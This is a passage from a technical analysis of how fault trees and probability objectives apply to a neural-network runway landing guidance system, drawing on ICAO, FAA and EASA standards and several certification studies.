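Radio landing aids can also give false guidance, and their standards limit it separately from lost guidance. ICAO's *Annex 10*, the international standard for these aids, defines integrity as the trust users can place in the correctness of the information, expressed as the probability of not sending out false guidance. Undetected erroneous guidance is therefore a failure of integrity. Guidance that disappears halfway down the approach is a failure of continuity, which is the probability of not losing the guidance signal during a short period.

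An instrument landing system sends out two radio beams from the ground. The localizer marks the runway's centreline and the glide path marks the descent. CAAP's *Adoption of ICAO Annex 10 Volume I Amendment 92* (2021), a circular from the Civil Aviation Authority of the Philippines, sets out the levels that ICAO assigns to each beam. Level 1 is for beams that do not meet Level 2 or whose performance nobody has demonstrated. The limits for the others, restated as probabilities of failure, are:

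| Level | False guidance, per landing | Lost guidance | Average time between losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ in 15 seconds | 1,000 hours |
| 3 | 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ in 15 seconds | 2,000 hours |
| 4 (localizer) | 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ in 30 seconds | 4,000 hours |

At Level 3, a beam is allowed to disappear in one 15-second period out of 500,000, but to give false guidance in only one landing out of two billion. The false-guidance limits for the two beams add up to 10⁻⁹ per landing, the same figure as the objective for a catastrophic condition.

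The standard is strictest when the pilot can see least. In the 1996 text, ICAO defines three categories of approach, which differ mainly in decision height, the height at which the pilot must go around unless they can see enough to land. It is at least 60 m in Category I and between 30 m and 60 m in Category II. Category III has a decision height below 30 m or none. Under the rules in the CAAP circular, beams for Categories II and III must reach at least Level 3, but Category I beams need not. Balduzzi and colleagues similarly rate wrong guidance as less severe when the pilot can see the runway. But a Category I pilot may see nothing until 60 m above the ground, whereas a pilot using Daedalean's advisory guidance should see the runway throughout. That makes the lower rating for advisory use easier to accept, if seeing the runway is enough to expose the error.

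There is a trade-off between integrity and continuity. Ground equipment monitors each beam and shuts it off if it drifts too far. The CAAP circular allows ten seconds for this with a Category I localizer but only two with a Category III one, in which time an aircraft flying at 70 m/s travels 140 m. A more sensitive monitor lets through less false guidance but also shuts off more good beams. Daedalean's prototype made the same kind of trade-off when it withheld guidance at Vero Beach, which protected integrity but reduced availability, a third measure that describes how often a system can do its job. For Category II, the FAA allows up to 5% of approaches to end in a go-around because of failures or poor performance of the landing system, a far higher rate than any regulator would accept for false guidance.

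Regulators can be more lenient about losses because a trained crew can respond to them. Under *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022), part of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rules for landing in poor visibility, a pilot whose autopilot drops out below the decision height should be able to go around by hand from any point down to touchdown, without exceptional skill, alertness or strength. This rule credits the pilot with flying the aircraft after an evident loss, while the advisory rating in the Daedalean study also credits the pilot with discovering that something is wrong.

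The figures for radio aids do not apply directly to a camera system. The beam limits cover only the transmitters on the ground. For satellite navigation, CAAP (2020) likewise applies the signal requirements to a receiver assumed to be fault-free, so failures of equipment on the aircraft need a separate assessment. Daedalean's system has no transmitter at the airfield, and nearly everything that could corrupt its guidance is on board. If its designers wanted to match a Level 3 landing system, the camera, networks, database and software would together have to meet the limits for both beams as well as the share of risk normally assigned to the aircraft's receiver.

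A satellite landing system is a closer comparison because it also calculates a position and depends on stored data. A ground station at the airport sends the aircraft corrections for the satellite signals and the path to follow. The FAA's low-visibility circular classifies corruption of this path data as hazardous, even with a crew on board, and requires the chance of undetected changes to it to be extremely remote. Balduzzi and colleagues rate undetected wrong guidance one class lower in advisory use, even when the cause is a wrong runway width in the database. The lower rating is defensible only because their pilot can see the runway.

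The *GBAS CAT III L1 Safety Assessment Report*, a European assessment of such a system, uses an integrity limit of 10⁻⁹ per landing in one of its fault trees. It applies this limit to each contributing element separately instead of dividing it among them. The stated reason is that the elements are independent, which the report leaves to be confirmed later. Even if they are independent, their probabilities add up, so ten elements that each just met the limit would give a total of about 10⁻⁸ per landing.

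The circular also contains a test that would suit learned guidance. Satellite faults can cause position errors that no monitor catches, and the FAA warns that their effect "may not be observable by the flight crew". EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.115 Performance demonstration* has the same aim, which is to keep undetected faults from making a landing outside safe limits unacceptably likely. The FAA does not let the manufacturer argue that satellite faults are rare. The manufacturer has to assume that a fault has happened and then show, for every possible size of error, that:

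Probability that the monitoring misses the error × probability that the aircraft then lands outside the limits ≤ 10⁻⁵

For example, the aircraft must touch down at least 60 m past the threshold, with its outer wheels no more than 21 m from the centreline of a 45 m wide runway. Very large errors pass the test because the monitoring catches them, as do very small ones because the aircraft still lands safely. The worst case is usually an error of intermediate size, large enough to make the landing unsafe but small enough to go undetected.

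An analyst could assess the pilot's check in advisory use in the same way, by multiplying the probability that the pilot misses an error by the probability that a missed error causes an accident. A sideways error of 1 m would go unnoticed and have no effect, and one of 200 m would be obvious in clear air. The analyst would have to repeat the calculation for errors between these sizes, in both 4 km visibility and sunshine, and for the wrong runway as well as the wrong position. The single row FC1-2-4 covers all these cases, so its "major" rating holds only if none of them has effects worse than major.

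## What goes into the fault tree for undetected wrong guidance?

Balduzzi and colleagues drew two fault trees for the advisory use of the Visual Landing System, one for wrong guidance without a warning (FC1-2-4) and one for lost guidance without a warning (FC1-2-2). They chose these two conditions because both had occurred on the 2021 flights. A full development would require analyzing every condition in the hazard tables.

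### The published tree for wrong guidance

The two events directly below the top event are "erroneous landing guidance" and "loss of indicating function". Their labels imply an AND gate, since the top event requires both wrong guidance and a missing warning. The labels below "erroneous landing guidance" imply OR gates, because any one of those causes would be enough.

The guidance branch covers two situations. In the first, the system extrapolates the runway's position instead of measuring it, because the detector network has not produced enough correct detections in a row to establish a track. In the second, the system has a track but calculates wrong quantities from it. The tree lists four causes for the second situation: the system locks onto the wrong runway, it locks onto something that is not a runway, the database holds wrong runway dimensions, or the crew selects the wrong runway.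 It is unclear from the labels alone whether the crew's mistake is a separate cause or a reason the system locks onto the wrong runway.

If it is separate, the tree has five minimal cut sets. Each combines the loss of the indicating function with one of these causes:

| Cause of the wrong guidance | Closest event on the 2021 flights |
|---|---|
| Too few correct detections in a row, so the system extrapolates | Two temporary losses of the runway in hard turns |
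| System locks on the wrong runway | A parallel runway came into view first, and the system withheld guidance |
| System locks on an object that is not a runway | The system briefly tracked a river with two bridges during cruise |
| Wrong runway dimensions in the database | Distance and height came out slightly too low |
| Crew selects the wrong runway | None reported |

Only the database error led to wrong guidance during an approach. The first cause matches the fault tree only loosely, because the slow computer ran the detector too rarely in the turns, and the tree has no box for that. Balduzzi and colleagues argue in the report that false detections can arise only near a real runway, because the system matches each detection with the database, but the prototype tracked the river between airports.

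Several causes in the tree lie outside the neural networks, so a more accurate network would do little about them. A network cannot correct a wrong runway width in the database or a wrong selection by the crew. The system may also lock onto the wrong runway without a network error, if the detector correctly finds two parallel runways but ordinary software matches the wrong one to the selected database entry.

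The tree gives no probabilities for its boxes, so it cannot show whether the design meets the objective for a major condition. Loss of the indicating function appears in every cut set. The prototype had no monitoring system that could report these failures, so that loss was certain, and each of the other causes was enough by itself to produce the top event.

Adding a monitor would not fully solve this, because a working monitor can still fail to detect an error. "Loss of indicating function" covers only a monitor that has stopped working, so it is too narrow a description of a missing warning. The prototype checked its own uncertainty, which is why it withheld guidance at Vero Beach. That check could not have caught the wrong runway width, because the width enters the calculation after the network has estimated its uncertainty. Multiplying the probability of a wrong width by the probability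 of a broken monitor would therefore give a far too low probability of undetected wrong guidance.

The pilot does not appear in the tree either. The major rating already depends on the pilot's check, so adding a box for "pilot fails to notice" under the AND gate would count the same safeguard twice.

### The tree for lost guidance

The tree for FC1-2-2 also appears to have an AND gate at the top, joining lost guidance to a lost indication. Guidance can be lost if the light sensor (presumably the camera's) fails, the system fails to prepare the image for the network, or the system fails to track the runway. Tracking fails if the detector loses the runway or its network misses it in several consecutive images.

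Those consecutive misses contribute to both trees, because the guidance may be wrong while the system extrapolates and is lost once the extrapolation ends. A shorter extrapolation limit therefore moves some of the risk from wrong guidance to lost guidance, which is the less severe condition in both uses.

### The missing leaf

Suppose the crew has selected the correct runway, the database is correct, and the system is tracking that runway. The extractor, the network that estimates the runway's geometry, then misestimates the angle between the runway's edges, which makes the aircraft's estimated height 30 m too high. No basic event in the published tree describes this error. The closest box is "incorrect derived quantities on a track", but the causes listed under it are wrong targets and wrong dimensions.

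In the report's list of functions, Balduzzi and colleagues divide the guidance function into five steps, from preparing the cropped image to calculating the deviations. The fault tree includes the database value used to calculate the pose, but it has no basic event for an error in any of the five steps themselves.

The omission is understandable, because the tree illustrates a failure seen in flight and none of the explained failures came from the extractor. Balduzzi and colleagues also use statistics to study the extractor's errors at length elsewhere in the report. But the tree has no leaf for those errors, so the calculation of the top event can't include the statistics.

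*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) includes an event of this kind in a fault tree for an autonomous underwater vehicle. The top event is the vehicle's failure to keep a safe distance from surrounding assets. The paper first traces how a misclassification by the learned component would pass through the rest of the vehicle and cause it to come too close. It then adds that chain of events to the tree as one path, joined to the others by gates.

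A closer precedent is *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), in which Paul, Prince and other GE engineers study a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Three cameras feed three separate networks, each of which estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. A flight management computer uses the three results to steer.

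The GE study lists failure conditions for the aircraft function, the perception system and the network itself. A network can give a wrong output for an ordinary image that it has not seen before. Paul and colleagues call this acceptable behaviour for a trained model and not necessarily a failure. They still classify it as a failure condition of the network because it can lead to incorrect steering, which they rate catastrophic. This event is missing from the Daedalean tree and belongs there because of its effect on the aircraft, whether or not it counts as a failure of the network.

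### The tree redrawn for autonomous use

The published tree needs only a few changes to cover autonomous use. The reconstruction below adds the extractor's error, faults in equipment and conventional software, and errors that a working monitor does not detect.

Top event (FC2-2-4): the autopilot receives wrong guidance and no warning. Both of the following are necessary (AND):

- The guidance error exceeds its allowed limit, for any one of these reasons (OR):
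  - The flight plan specifies the wrong runway.
  - The system locks on another runway.
  - The system locks on a taxiway, road or other object.
  - The database holds the wrong width, slope or position for the runway.
  - The detector misses the runway, and the extrapolated pose drifts too far.
  - The extractor misreads the correct runway, although no equipment has failed.
  - A fault in the camera, computer or conventional software corrupts the result.
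- No warning reaches the autopilot or the system above it, for any one of these reasons (OR):
  - The monitor has failed.
  - The monitor is working but does not recognise the error.

The tree has seven causes on one side and two on the other, which gives fourteen cut sets of two events each if the events are independent. For example, the cut set "extractor misreads the runway" and "monitor does not recognise the error" includes no equipment failure.

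In the redrawn tree, locking onto the wrong runway can contribute to a catastrophic condition. In the Daedalean study, however, Balduzzi and colleagues assign runway detection development assurance level D for autonomous use, because their hazard table rates every failure of that function as minor. Level D is hard to justify unless something independent would reliably catch a wrong-runway error.

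Position errors are also hard to represent in a fault tree, because they add up, while an event in the tree either happens or does not. Suppose the requirements allow a height error of 3 m. A wrong runway width makes the height 2 m too large, and the extractor makes it another 2 m too large. The total error of 4 m exceeds the limit, but a tree that counts an error as a leaf event only if it exceeds 3 m by itself would miss this case.

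One remedy is to divide the allowance between the sources of error. If the database and the extractor were the only two sources, the analyst could allow 1 m for the database and 2 m for the extractor, and define each leaf as an error larger than that source's share. The total could then exceed 3 m only if at least one leaf had occurred. This is somewhat pessimistic, because an extractor error of 2.5 m would count as a failure even when the database was perfect. It also doesn't settle whether the extractor's leaf can be given a probability.

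### Events that belong under several branches

The fourteen cut sets assume that whatever makes the guidance wrong does not also disable the warning. In this system, several conditions could do both:

| Shared event | How it could make the guidance wrong | How it could prevent a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry in the runway database | The system matches the wrong runway or calculates the wrong pose | A monitor checks the aircraft's position against the same entry |
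| Poor image, for example from glare or haze | The detector misses the runway, or the extractor misreads it | The image still passes the checks on brightness and contrast |
| Gap in the training data | The extractor misreads an unfamiliar scene | All four networks in the ensemble agree on the wrong answer |
| Error in the satellite position | The system receives a misleading aid to runway selection | A monitor uses the same position to decide whether guidance is valid |
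| Fault in the shared computer | The calculation produces a wrong pose | The monitoring program stops or works on corrupt data |

These links follow from the design that Balduzzi and colleagues describe. One planned monitor takes a rough position from satellite navigation and inertial sensors and checks whether the aircraft is inside the operating limits. With the runway database, it can also determine whether a runway should be in view. Another monitor measures properties of the image, such as brightness and sharpness. A third uses the ensemble's uncertainty estimate. The prototype also used satellite position to help select the runway.

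An event that appears in two places in the diagram is still one event, and the analyst has to treat it as one when working out the cut sets. Let E stand for an extractor error with some separate cause and M for a monitor that fails to warn for some separate reason. Let G stand for a gap in the training data that causes a wrong estimate and also makes the ensemble confident in it. The relevant part of the tree is then:

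(E OR G) AND (M OR G) = G OR (E AND M)

G is a minimal cut set by itself, although the diagram shows an AND gate above it. If the analyst gave the two appearances of G different names, the calculation would multiply their probabilities as if they were independent events, hiding the most important path in the tree.

The leaves on the guidance side also affect one another. The extractor was trained only on cropped images that contain a runway. If the detector mistakes a road for a runway, the extractor receives an input it was never meant to handle, and its output could be almost anything. An analyst therefore cannot assume that the extractor's error rate on real runways still applies after a detector error.

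Adding more networks does not remove the need for this analysis. The design in the GE study requires the flight management computer to announce a failure when all three perception units disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This check would miss a mistake that all three networks make, because their outputs would agree. Paul and colleagues describe the three units as a simple example of redundancy and do not show that their errors are independent.

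### The Smart Eye assessment

In *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén carry out a similar assessment for a hypothetical landing aid called the Smart Eye. The work comes from Mälardalen University and the Swedish aircraft maker Saab. The Smart Eye helps a pilot land in fog with an enhanced vision system, which displays the scene ahead using sensors such as infrared cameras. Neural networks detect nine kinds of reference object, including approach lights, threshold markings and the runway surface. The pilot may continue the descent only after certain objects have been identified, first at the decision height and again at 100 feet (about 30 m) above the touchdown zone.

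The most severe condition in the Smart Eye's hazard table is an identified object "tied to wrong static reference objects", meaning the system matches what it sees to the wrong entry in its map of the airport. Forsberg and colleagues rate this catastrophic even with a pilot on board, because the pilot cannot detect the error in fog. Wrong guidance from Daedalean's advisory system was rated major only because its pilot can see the runway. Under the Smart Eye's hazard assessment, the probability of a wrong match must be below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and no single fault may cause one.

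The Smart Eye's tree for this condition has an AND gate with two inputs. The first is a wrong object from the learned part of the system. This can happen if the network identifies the wrong object or one that does not exist, if the stored detections are corrupt, or if a sensor gives wrong data that its monitor does not detect. The second input is an airport map that is corrupt or out of date. The gate represents a cross-check, because the system ignores any detected object that does not match the map. This tree therefore includes the network's mistakes, whereas Daedalean's omits the extractor's.

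Forsberg and colleagues give no failure rates for this tree but judge the top event extremely unlikely. That judgement is too confident, because they assume that a correct map will expose every wrong identification. The Smart Eye uses the aircraft's position, altitude and attitude to locate the objects it sees. If two parallel runways 200 m apart have similar lights and markings, and the aircraft's position is wrong by 200 m in the direction from one to the other, the system could match every object on one runway with its counterpart on the other, even though the network and the map are both correct. The tree has no leaf for this position error, which would break the rule against single faults unless something else checks the position.

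The tree for losing the reference objects has three branches: the input sensors, a network that detects nothing, and the computer hardware with its power supply and interfaces. Forsberg and colleagues do use failure rates here, which they invented for the example. With these rates, the design meets the limits of 10⁻³ per hour above the decision height and 10⁻⁵ below it, but not the limit of 10⁻⁷ for the last 100 feet, because it has no backup.

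One proposed design uses two networks, one for lights and one for surfaces and markings, each relying mainly on a different sensor. Because the pilot may continue based on either group of objects, one network could fail without ending the approach. If the sensors were independent, the OR gate joining them in the loss tree would become an AND gate.

Forsberg and colleagues expect this arrangement to improve integrity as well, but they have not tested it. It could instead reduce integrity. If either group is enough to allow the descent, a wrong result from either network could mislead the pilot if it passed the cross-check. The two networks would then sit under an OR gate in the tree for wrong identification. Requiring both groups to agree would reduce that risk but cause more go-arounds.

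Forsberg and colleagues conclude that neural networks can fit into the ordinary sequence of safety assessments but make common-cause analysis difficult. Two networks trained differently for the same task may still miss the same objects or report the same false ones. Different training alone therefore does not justify placing their errors under an AND gate as independent events.

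## Can a neural network's error have a probability in a fault tree?

The redrawn tree for autonomous use includes the event "the extractor misreads the correct runway, although no equipment has failed". An analyst needs a probability for this event to calculate the probability of the top event. The analyst can get one from a failure rate for a camera, which may break at any time, but not for a trained network, which repeats the same error whenever it receives the same image.

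Engineers call a failure random if it occurs at an unpredictable time, as when a wire breaks, and systematic if it always occurs under the same circumstances. Fault trees are built for random events. If a neural network always errs on some images and never on others, the probability of an error on any given image seems to be either one or zero.

### Where the probability comes from

Pai's answer is that the chance lies in the images the network receives. His argument has four premises:

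1. A network that no longer learns gives the same output whenever it receives the same input.
2. Each input has a correct output, so the network is either always right or always wrong on that input.
3. Inputs arrive with certain relative frequencies. An aircraft meets some combinations of runway, light and weather often and others rarely.
4. A fault tree can use any event that has a probability, whether or not a physical breakdown causes it.

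The first three premises imply that wrong outputs also occur with a certain relative frequency. Pai defines the network's failure probability as that frequency:

Failure probability = sum over all inputs x of [1 if the network is wrong on x, otherwise 0] × Pr(x)

Pr(x) is the probability that the next input is x. The failure probability is therefore the sum of Pr(x) over all inputs on which the network is wrong, or an integral if the inputs vary continuously. This number can then be used in the fault tree because of the fourth premise.

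A toy example with five kinds of image and invented numbers shows how the formula works. In it, the network treats all images of one kind alike.

| Kind of image | Share of approaches | Network's output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 60% | Right | 0 |
| Haze | 25% | Right | 0 |
| Rain | 10% | Right | 0 |
| Glare from a low sun | 4% | Wrong | 0.04 |
| Snow beside the runway | 1% | Wrong | 0.01 |
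| All approaches | 100% | | 0.05 |

The failure probability is 0.05, although nothing in the network is random. The network always fails in glare and never in clear air, so the probability depends on how often the aircraft flies into glare.

Hardware faults resemble a neural network's errors more than they seem to. A connector corrodes because of moisture, vibration and the quality of its plating, and someone who knew all of these exactly might predict when it would fail. Analysts treat the failure as random because they cannot track how these causes vary between aircraft.

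Pai's network only detects whether an image shows a no-entry sign, so its output is either right or wrong. A position estimate is almost never exactly right, so the analyst has to choose how large an error counts as a failure. In *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a master's thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, Dalla Corte (2026) proposes the exceedance rate, which is the share of test samples on which the error exceeds a safety threshold. This rate estimates the failure probability if the test data represent real operations, the true values in the data are accurate, conditions do not change over time, and exceeding the threshold amounts to a failure.

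Average error, the more usual measure, does not determine the failure probability. One network might always be wrong by 1 m, while another is exact on 99% of images and wrong by 100 m on the rest. Both have an average error of 1 m, but if an error above 10 m counts as a failure, the first never fails and the second has a 1% probability of failure. Pai proves that generalization error, the expected error on new inputs, equals the failure probability if every wrong answer counts as 1 and every right answer as 0, but not if engineers measure the error in metres.

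### Three treatments of the same network

Whether to accept Pai's argument matters a great deal to the result. Take a landing system in which hardware faults cause undetected wrong guidance with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ per landing. The network produces wrong guidance on one landing in 1,000, and a monitor misses one in 1,000 of those errors. An analyst could treat the network in three ways:

| Treatment | Probability entered for the network's error | Calculated total per landing |
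|---|---|---|
| Leave its errors out and rely on careful development | None | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Enter its errors as a basic event | 10⁻³ | About 10⁻⁶ |
| Give it no credit and assume it is wrong | 1 | About 10⁻³ |

The fault tree's total probability depends on how good the network is only if the analyst includes the network's errors as a basic event. The system then meets the objective of 10⁻⁵ for a major condition but misses the objective of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic condition by a factor of 1,000. It meets both objectives if the analyst leaves the errors out, and neither if the analyst gives the network no credit.

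#### Leaving the errors out

The industry treats conventional software this way. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), EASA adds that analysts still consider mistakes in the program a possible common cause, and that designers protect against them through the system's architecture.

Pai follows this convention for ordinary software. His fault tree for a system that warns taxiing crews of restricted areas omits logic errors in the braking controller and the flight warning system, but includes the network's failure to detect a sign. He acknowledges that including this failure departs from recommended practice, which allows only hardware failures as basic events.

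His premises do not justify the distinction, because they hold for any fixed program. A program with a mistake in it is also wrong on a fixed set of inputs, which also arrive with some frequency. Software engineers made this argument long before anyone proposed neural networks for aircraft. They use "operational profile" for the expected mix of inputs and "probability of failure on demand" for the chance that a program fails when it has to act. As Pai notes, researchers have since applied both ideas to neural networks. Critics of failure probabilities for software objected mainly that nobody could run enough tests to demonstrate the very low values aviation requires, and that objection applies to networks too.

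The distinction between programs and networks is justified because developers correct the mistakes they find in a program but cannot correct a network in the same way. They expect a network to be wrong on some fraction of inputs, measure that fraction, and accept the network if it is small enough. If a test report gives an error rate of 0.1%, errors of that kind will continue in service. Leaving them out of the fault tree would assign a probability of zero to a known cause of wrong guidance.

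#### Entering them as a basic event

EASA's concept paper supports this treatment in part. If a safety assessment has to be quantitative, EASA wants the network's performance figures to provide a conservative estimate of the probability of each failure mode. The paper outlines one way to produce this estimate. The applicant lists the ways the learned component can fail, chooses measures that reflect the hazard, and converts those measures into probabilities. The applicant then adds a margin for worse performance on new data and works out how later processing, such as a filter, changes the result.

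EASA presents this as a possible approach rather than final guidance. In a footnote, it concedes that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation. EASA also says it will at first accept learned components only if they have no items at development assurance level A or B. Advisory landing guidance could fall within that limit because its wrong output is classed as major, but autonomous guidance could not because its wrong output is classed as catastrophic.

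The rules are still developing. EASA has proposed detailed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation. According to *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale trade article, EASA still intends to limit the criticality of AI systems at first. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still listed the next issue of its concept paper, Issue 03, as "proposed".

#### Giving the network no credit

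Designers can also rely entirely on the parts around the network for safety. The closest established method is ASTM F3269-17, a standard practice for unmanned aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by EASA and Daedalean, explains that in this method a safety monitor watches a complex function, and a switch hands control to a simpler recovery function if the monitor detects danger. The monitor, switch and recovery function need strong assurance, while the complex function can have less. Assuming that the complex function is always wrong goes further than the standard does. EASA does not recognise the standard as an acceptable means of compliance.

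Cima and colleagues mention a taxiing system built on this pattern, in which a network finds the centreline. The monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show that it has strayed too far, or if a conventional vision program disagrees with the network. A third check looks for unfamiliar images, but its designers do not trust it enough to rely on it for safety.

With this method, the analyst does not have to defend an error rate for the network, but the monitor must be far more reliable. In the example above, the monitor would have to miss fewer than one wrong output in a billion for autonomous use. On a large aeroplane, a monitor could not be the only protection. If the network is always wrong, a failure of the monitor is enough to cause a catastrophe, which the single-failure rule forbids.

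Cima and colleagues doubt that the method can work in general. A taxiing aircraft can brake to a stop, but stopping on an active runway may not be safe, and other tasks have no simple recovery. Detecting wrong guidance may also be as hard as producing the right guidance. They argue that if the monitor has to be that complex, designers would probably do better to put the complexity into the main system.

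Assuming an error probability of one also causes a problem in the fault tree for lost guidance. If the network were wrong on every approach and the monitor caught every error, the aircraft would never receive guidance. Loss of guidance with a warning is only a minor failure condition, but its probability objective is still about 10⁻³. Engineers therefore need a realistic error rate for the network, although one in 1,000 is far easier to demonstrate than one in a billion.

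### When the mix of inputs is unknown or changes

Under Pai's definition, the failure probability depends on how often each input arrives, so it is a property of both the network and its environment. If an operator moved the toy system to a northern airport where 10% of approaches had glare and 5% had snow, its failure probability would rise from 0.05 to 0.15, even though the network had not changed.

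Pai accepts that engineers may not know the exact mix of inputs, in which case they can only estimate the true failure probability from test data that represent real operations. His main reply is that he uses the fault tree to set requirements, not to verify them. "The network shall be wrong on no more than one approach in 1,000" is a meaningful requirement even before anyone knows whether the network meets it.

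That reply works for the preliminary safety assessment, in which analysts divide the permitted probability among the parts. The final assessment needs evidence that each part stays within its share, and the unknown mix of inputs is still a problem there. According to Cima and colleagues, any guarantee about new data requires the images used in development and those met in operation to come from the same distribution, which is a demanding condition.

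This is hard to check for images because a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and many statistical methods for comparing distributions work badly with so many. Engineers can instead compare a few simpler properties, such as altitude, brightness and contrast. If these differ between the two sets, the images come from different distributions, but even if they match, the images may still differ in some way that nobody measured.

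To account for changes over time, Pai proposes stating how long the mix of inputs should remain stable and applying the probability only to that period. EASA would have the applicant decide in advance which data to record in service, which measures to track and what values should trigger action. It also suggests repeating the original safety analysis with the recorded data. In the toy case, recording how many approaches had glare or snow would reveal the rise from 0.05 to 0.15, even if nobody had yet reported wrong guidance.

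The formula also covers only inputs inside the operational design domain. If a network is wrong on 0.1% of approaches inside its domain and half of those outside it, and 1% of approaches are outside, the overall failure probability is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.6%. That is six times the probability inside the domain. An analyst could add a separate event to the tree, "the aircraft is outside the domain and the system does not detect it". EASA expects systems to monitor for departures from the domain and respond safely.

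### When an average hides one runway

A system might serve 1,000 equally busy runways, always misjudge the aircraft's height at one of them, and never make an error at the others. Its failure probability per landing is 10⁻³ averaged over all runways, but 1 at the runway where it misjudges height.

If a hardware fault has the same average rate but strikes independently on one landing in 1,000, the chance that it spoils two landings in a row is one in a million. But at the bad runway, a pilot who goes around and tries again will receive the same wrong guidance, because the runway causes the error.

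EASA warns that such error estimates are averages and that the safety assessment should account for this. It asks applicants to look for parts of the operational design domain where errors are concentrated and to deal with them, for instance by changing the architecture or restricting use. If the runway in the example were known, the operator could exclude it.

Dalla Corte proposes two limits, one for the whole test set and another for its worst parts. In his illustration, the developers divide 7,284 images into six groups by light and visibility. The exceedance rate is 0.3% by day in good visibility, 4.8% at night with visibility below 1 km, and 0.8% across all the images. His suggested limits for a catastrophic condition are 1% overall, minus a margin for new data, and 1.5% in the worst groups. The system could pass the overall limit if the margin were less than 0.2 percentage points, but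 its rate at night in low visibility is about three times the limit for the worst groups. The developers would then have to retrain the network or remove night-time, low-visibility conditions from its domain.

These limits are his own proposals, and he says those for the two most severe classes need more study. They are also far above the FAA's objectives, because he applies them to single outputs of the learned component and relies on the rest of the system to reduce the risk further.

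Dividing the data helps only if the developers choose the right groups. If the network always fails on one runway, dividing by light and visibility would not reveal it, because that runway's images would be spread across all six groups. Dividing by runway as well would reveal it, but each group would then have fewer images, making the estimates less certain. In the illustration, the worst group has only 96 images, and its error rate is based on about five errors.

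The FAA already limits the risk that remains after a latent failure, a danger that an average would hide. Capping the failure probability at each runway would apply the same principle to neural-network guidance.

### When a probability expresses ignorance

A new airport has unusual runway markings, and the engineers think there is a 10% chance that the network will misread them. If it does, it will misread them on every landing. Over 1,000 landings, the system will therefore fail either 1,000 times or not at all. A hardware fault with a probability of 10% per landing would cause about 100 failures. The expected number of failures is 100 in both cases, so the same 0.1 in a fault tree could represent either situation.

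Under Pai's definition, 0.1 would be the wrong entry for the new airport, because the failure probability there is either zero or one. The engineers do not know which, but they could find out by flying a few test approaches. With a random hardware fault, no investigation would let them predict which landing it will disrupt.

EASA makes a similar division. It wants applicants to assess the effects of aleatoric uncertainty, such as sensor noise, at system level and to allow for them in any calculation. It deals with epistemic uncertainty, or missing knowledge, through the rigour of the learning process, which keeps part of the conventional treatment of software.

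A gap in the training data is a difficult case for this division because it is epistemic but can repeatedly produce wrong guidance in service. An analyst who left the gap entirely to the development process would omit the resulting errors from the fault tree's total. The margin that EASA requires for new data covers some of this risk if the test data include the kind of image missing from the training data.

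Engineers can separate ignorance from chance by stating two numbers, an upper limit for the failure probability and their confidence in that limit. Dalla Corte does this by adding a margin to the measured exceedance rate. If the measured rate were 0.3% and the margin 0.2 percentage points, the analyst would enter 0.5% in the fault tree. He allows at most a one in 10,000 chance that the margin is too small. A margin that is too small would affect every aircraft that carries the network, so the analyst should not multiply this chance into the probability for a single landing.

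Uncertainty alone does not rule out including a probability for a network's error in a fault tree. As EASA points out, hardware failure rates are also imprecise, and existing guidance already requires analysts to allow for that without compromising safety. The probability for a new network is less certain, however, because it rests only on test data, while a connector's failure rate may rest on years of service in many aircraft.

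### Faults and insufficiencies in cars

The car industry has a separate standard for systems that cause harm without a fault. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, while ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. A camera that cannot recognise a pedestrian in glare has a functional insufficiency even if it works as designed. The glare is a triggering condition, a circumstance that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour.

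The same distinction could make the landing system's fault tree clearer. The event "the extractor misreads the runway" becomes an AND gate with the inputs "the network cannot read runways in glare" and "the aircraft approaches in glare". The first is a permanent property of the network, so its probability is one once testing has confirmed it. The second varies from landing to landing, and engineers can measure its frequency, which is 0.04 in the toy case.

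An analyst can draw such a gate only for known insufficiencies. The rest have to go into a single event, whose probability comes from the rate of test errors that the other gates don't cover.

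## What requirements are given to the learned component?

Developers need requirements that specify what each part of the system must do, how well and in which conditions, because they cannot test a box in a fault tree. In ordinary avionics, engineers allocate every system requirement to hardware or software and divide the system into items accordingly. Developers then follow DO-178C, the current edition of DO-178, for software items and DO-254 for complex hardware items. A neural network fits neither guideline well, because its behaviour comes mostly from its training images rather than from anything a programmer wrote.

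### Hardware, software and data

Balduzzi and colleagues allocate system requirements to hardware, software or data. Data requirements define the network's inputs and outputs and the conditions in which it must work. Engineers meet them by designing the network and choosing images for training and testing. The inference engine, which is the program or chip that runs the trained network, has ordinary software or hardware requirements, as do the processing steps before and after it.

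This gives four types of item:

| | Without a neural network | With a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware item | Hardware requirements | Hardware and data requirements |
| Software item | Software requirements | Software and data requirements |

No item has data requirements alone, because nobody could verify such an item independently. A trained network is a long list of numbers, called weights, which do nothing until an engine applies them to an image. Suppose a data requirement limits the error in the left-right angle to 1°. To test it, engineers must run the network on an engine after other software has cropped and resized the image. If the aircraft's engine rounds the weights more coarsely than the training computer did, the same network could pass on one machine and fail on the other. A test result therefore applies to the weights, the engine and the image processing together.

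A newer standard, which SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been drafting as ARP6983/ED-324, draws the boundary differently. It groups the trained model with the processing of its inputs and outputs as a "machine learning constituent", an extra layer between the system and its items. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that engineers cannot check item by item whether the installed model still behaves like the trained one, so they have to check after integrating the model into the surrounding software or system.

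### Sample requirements for the landing estimator

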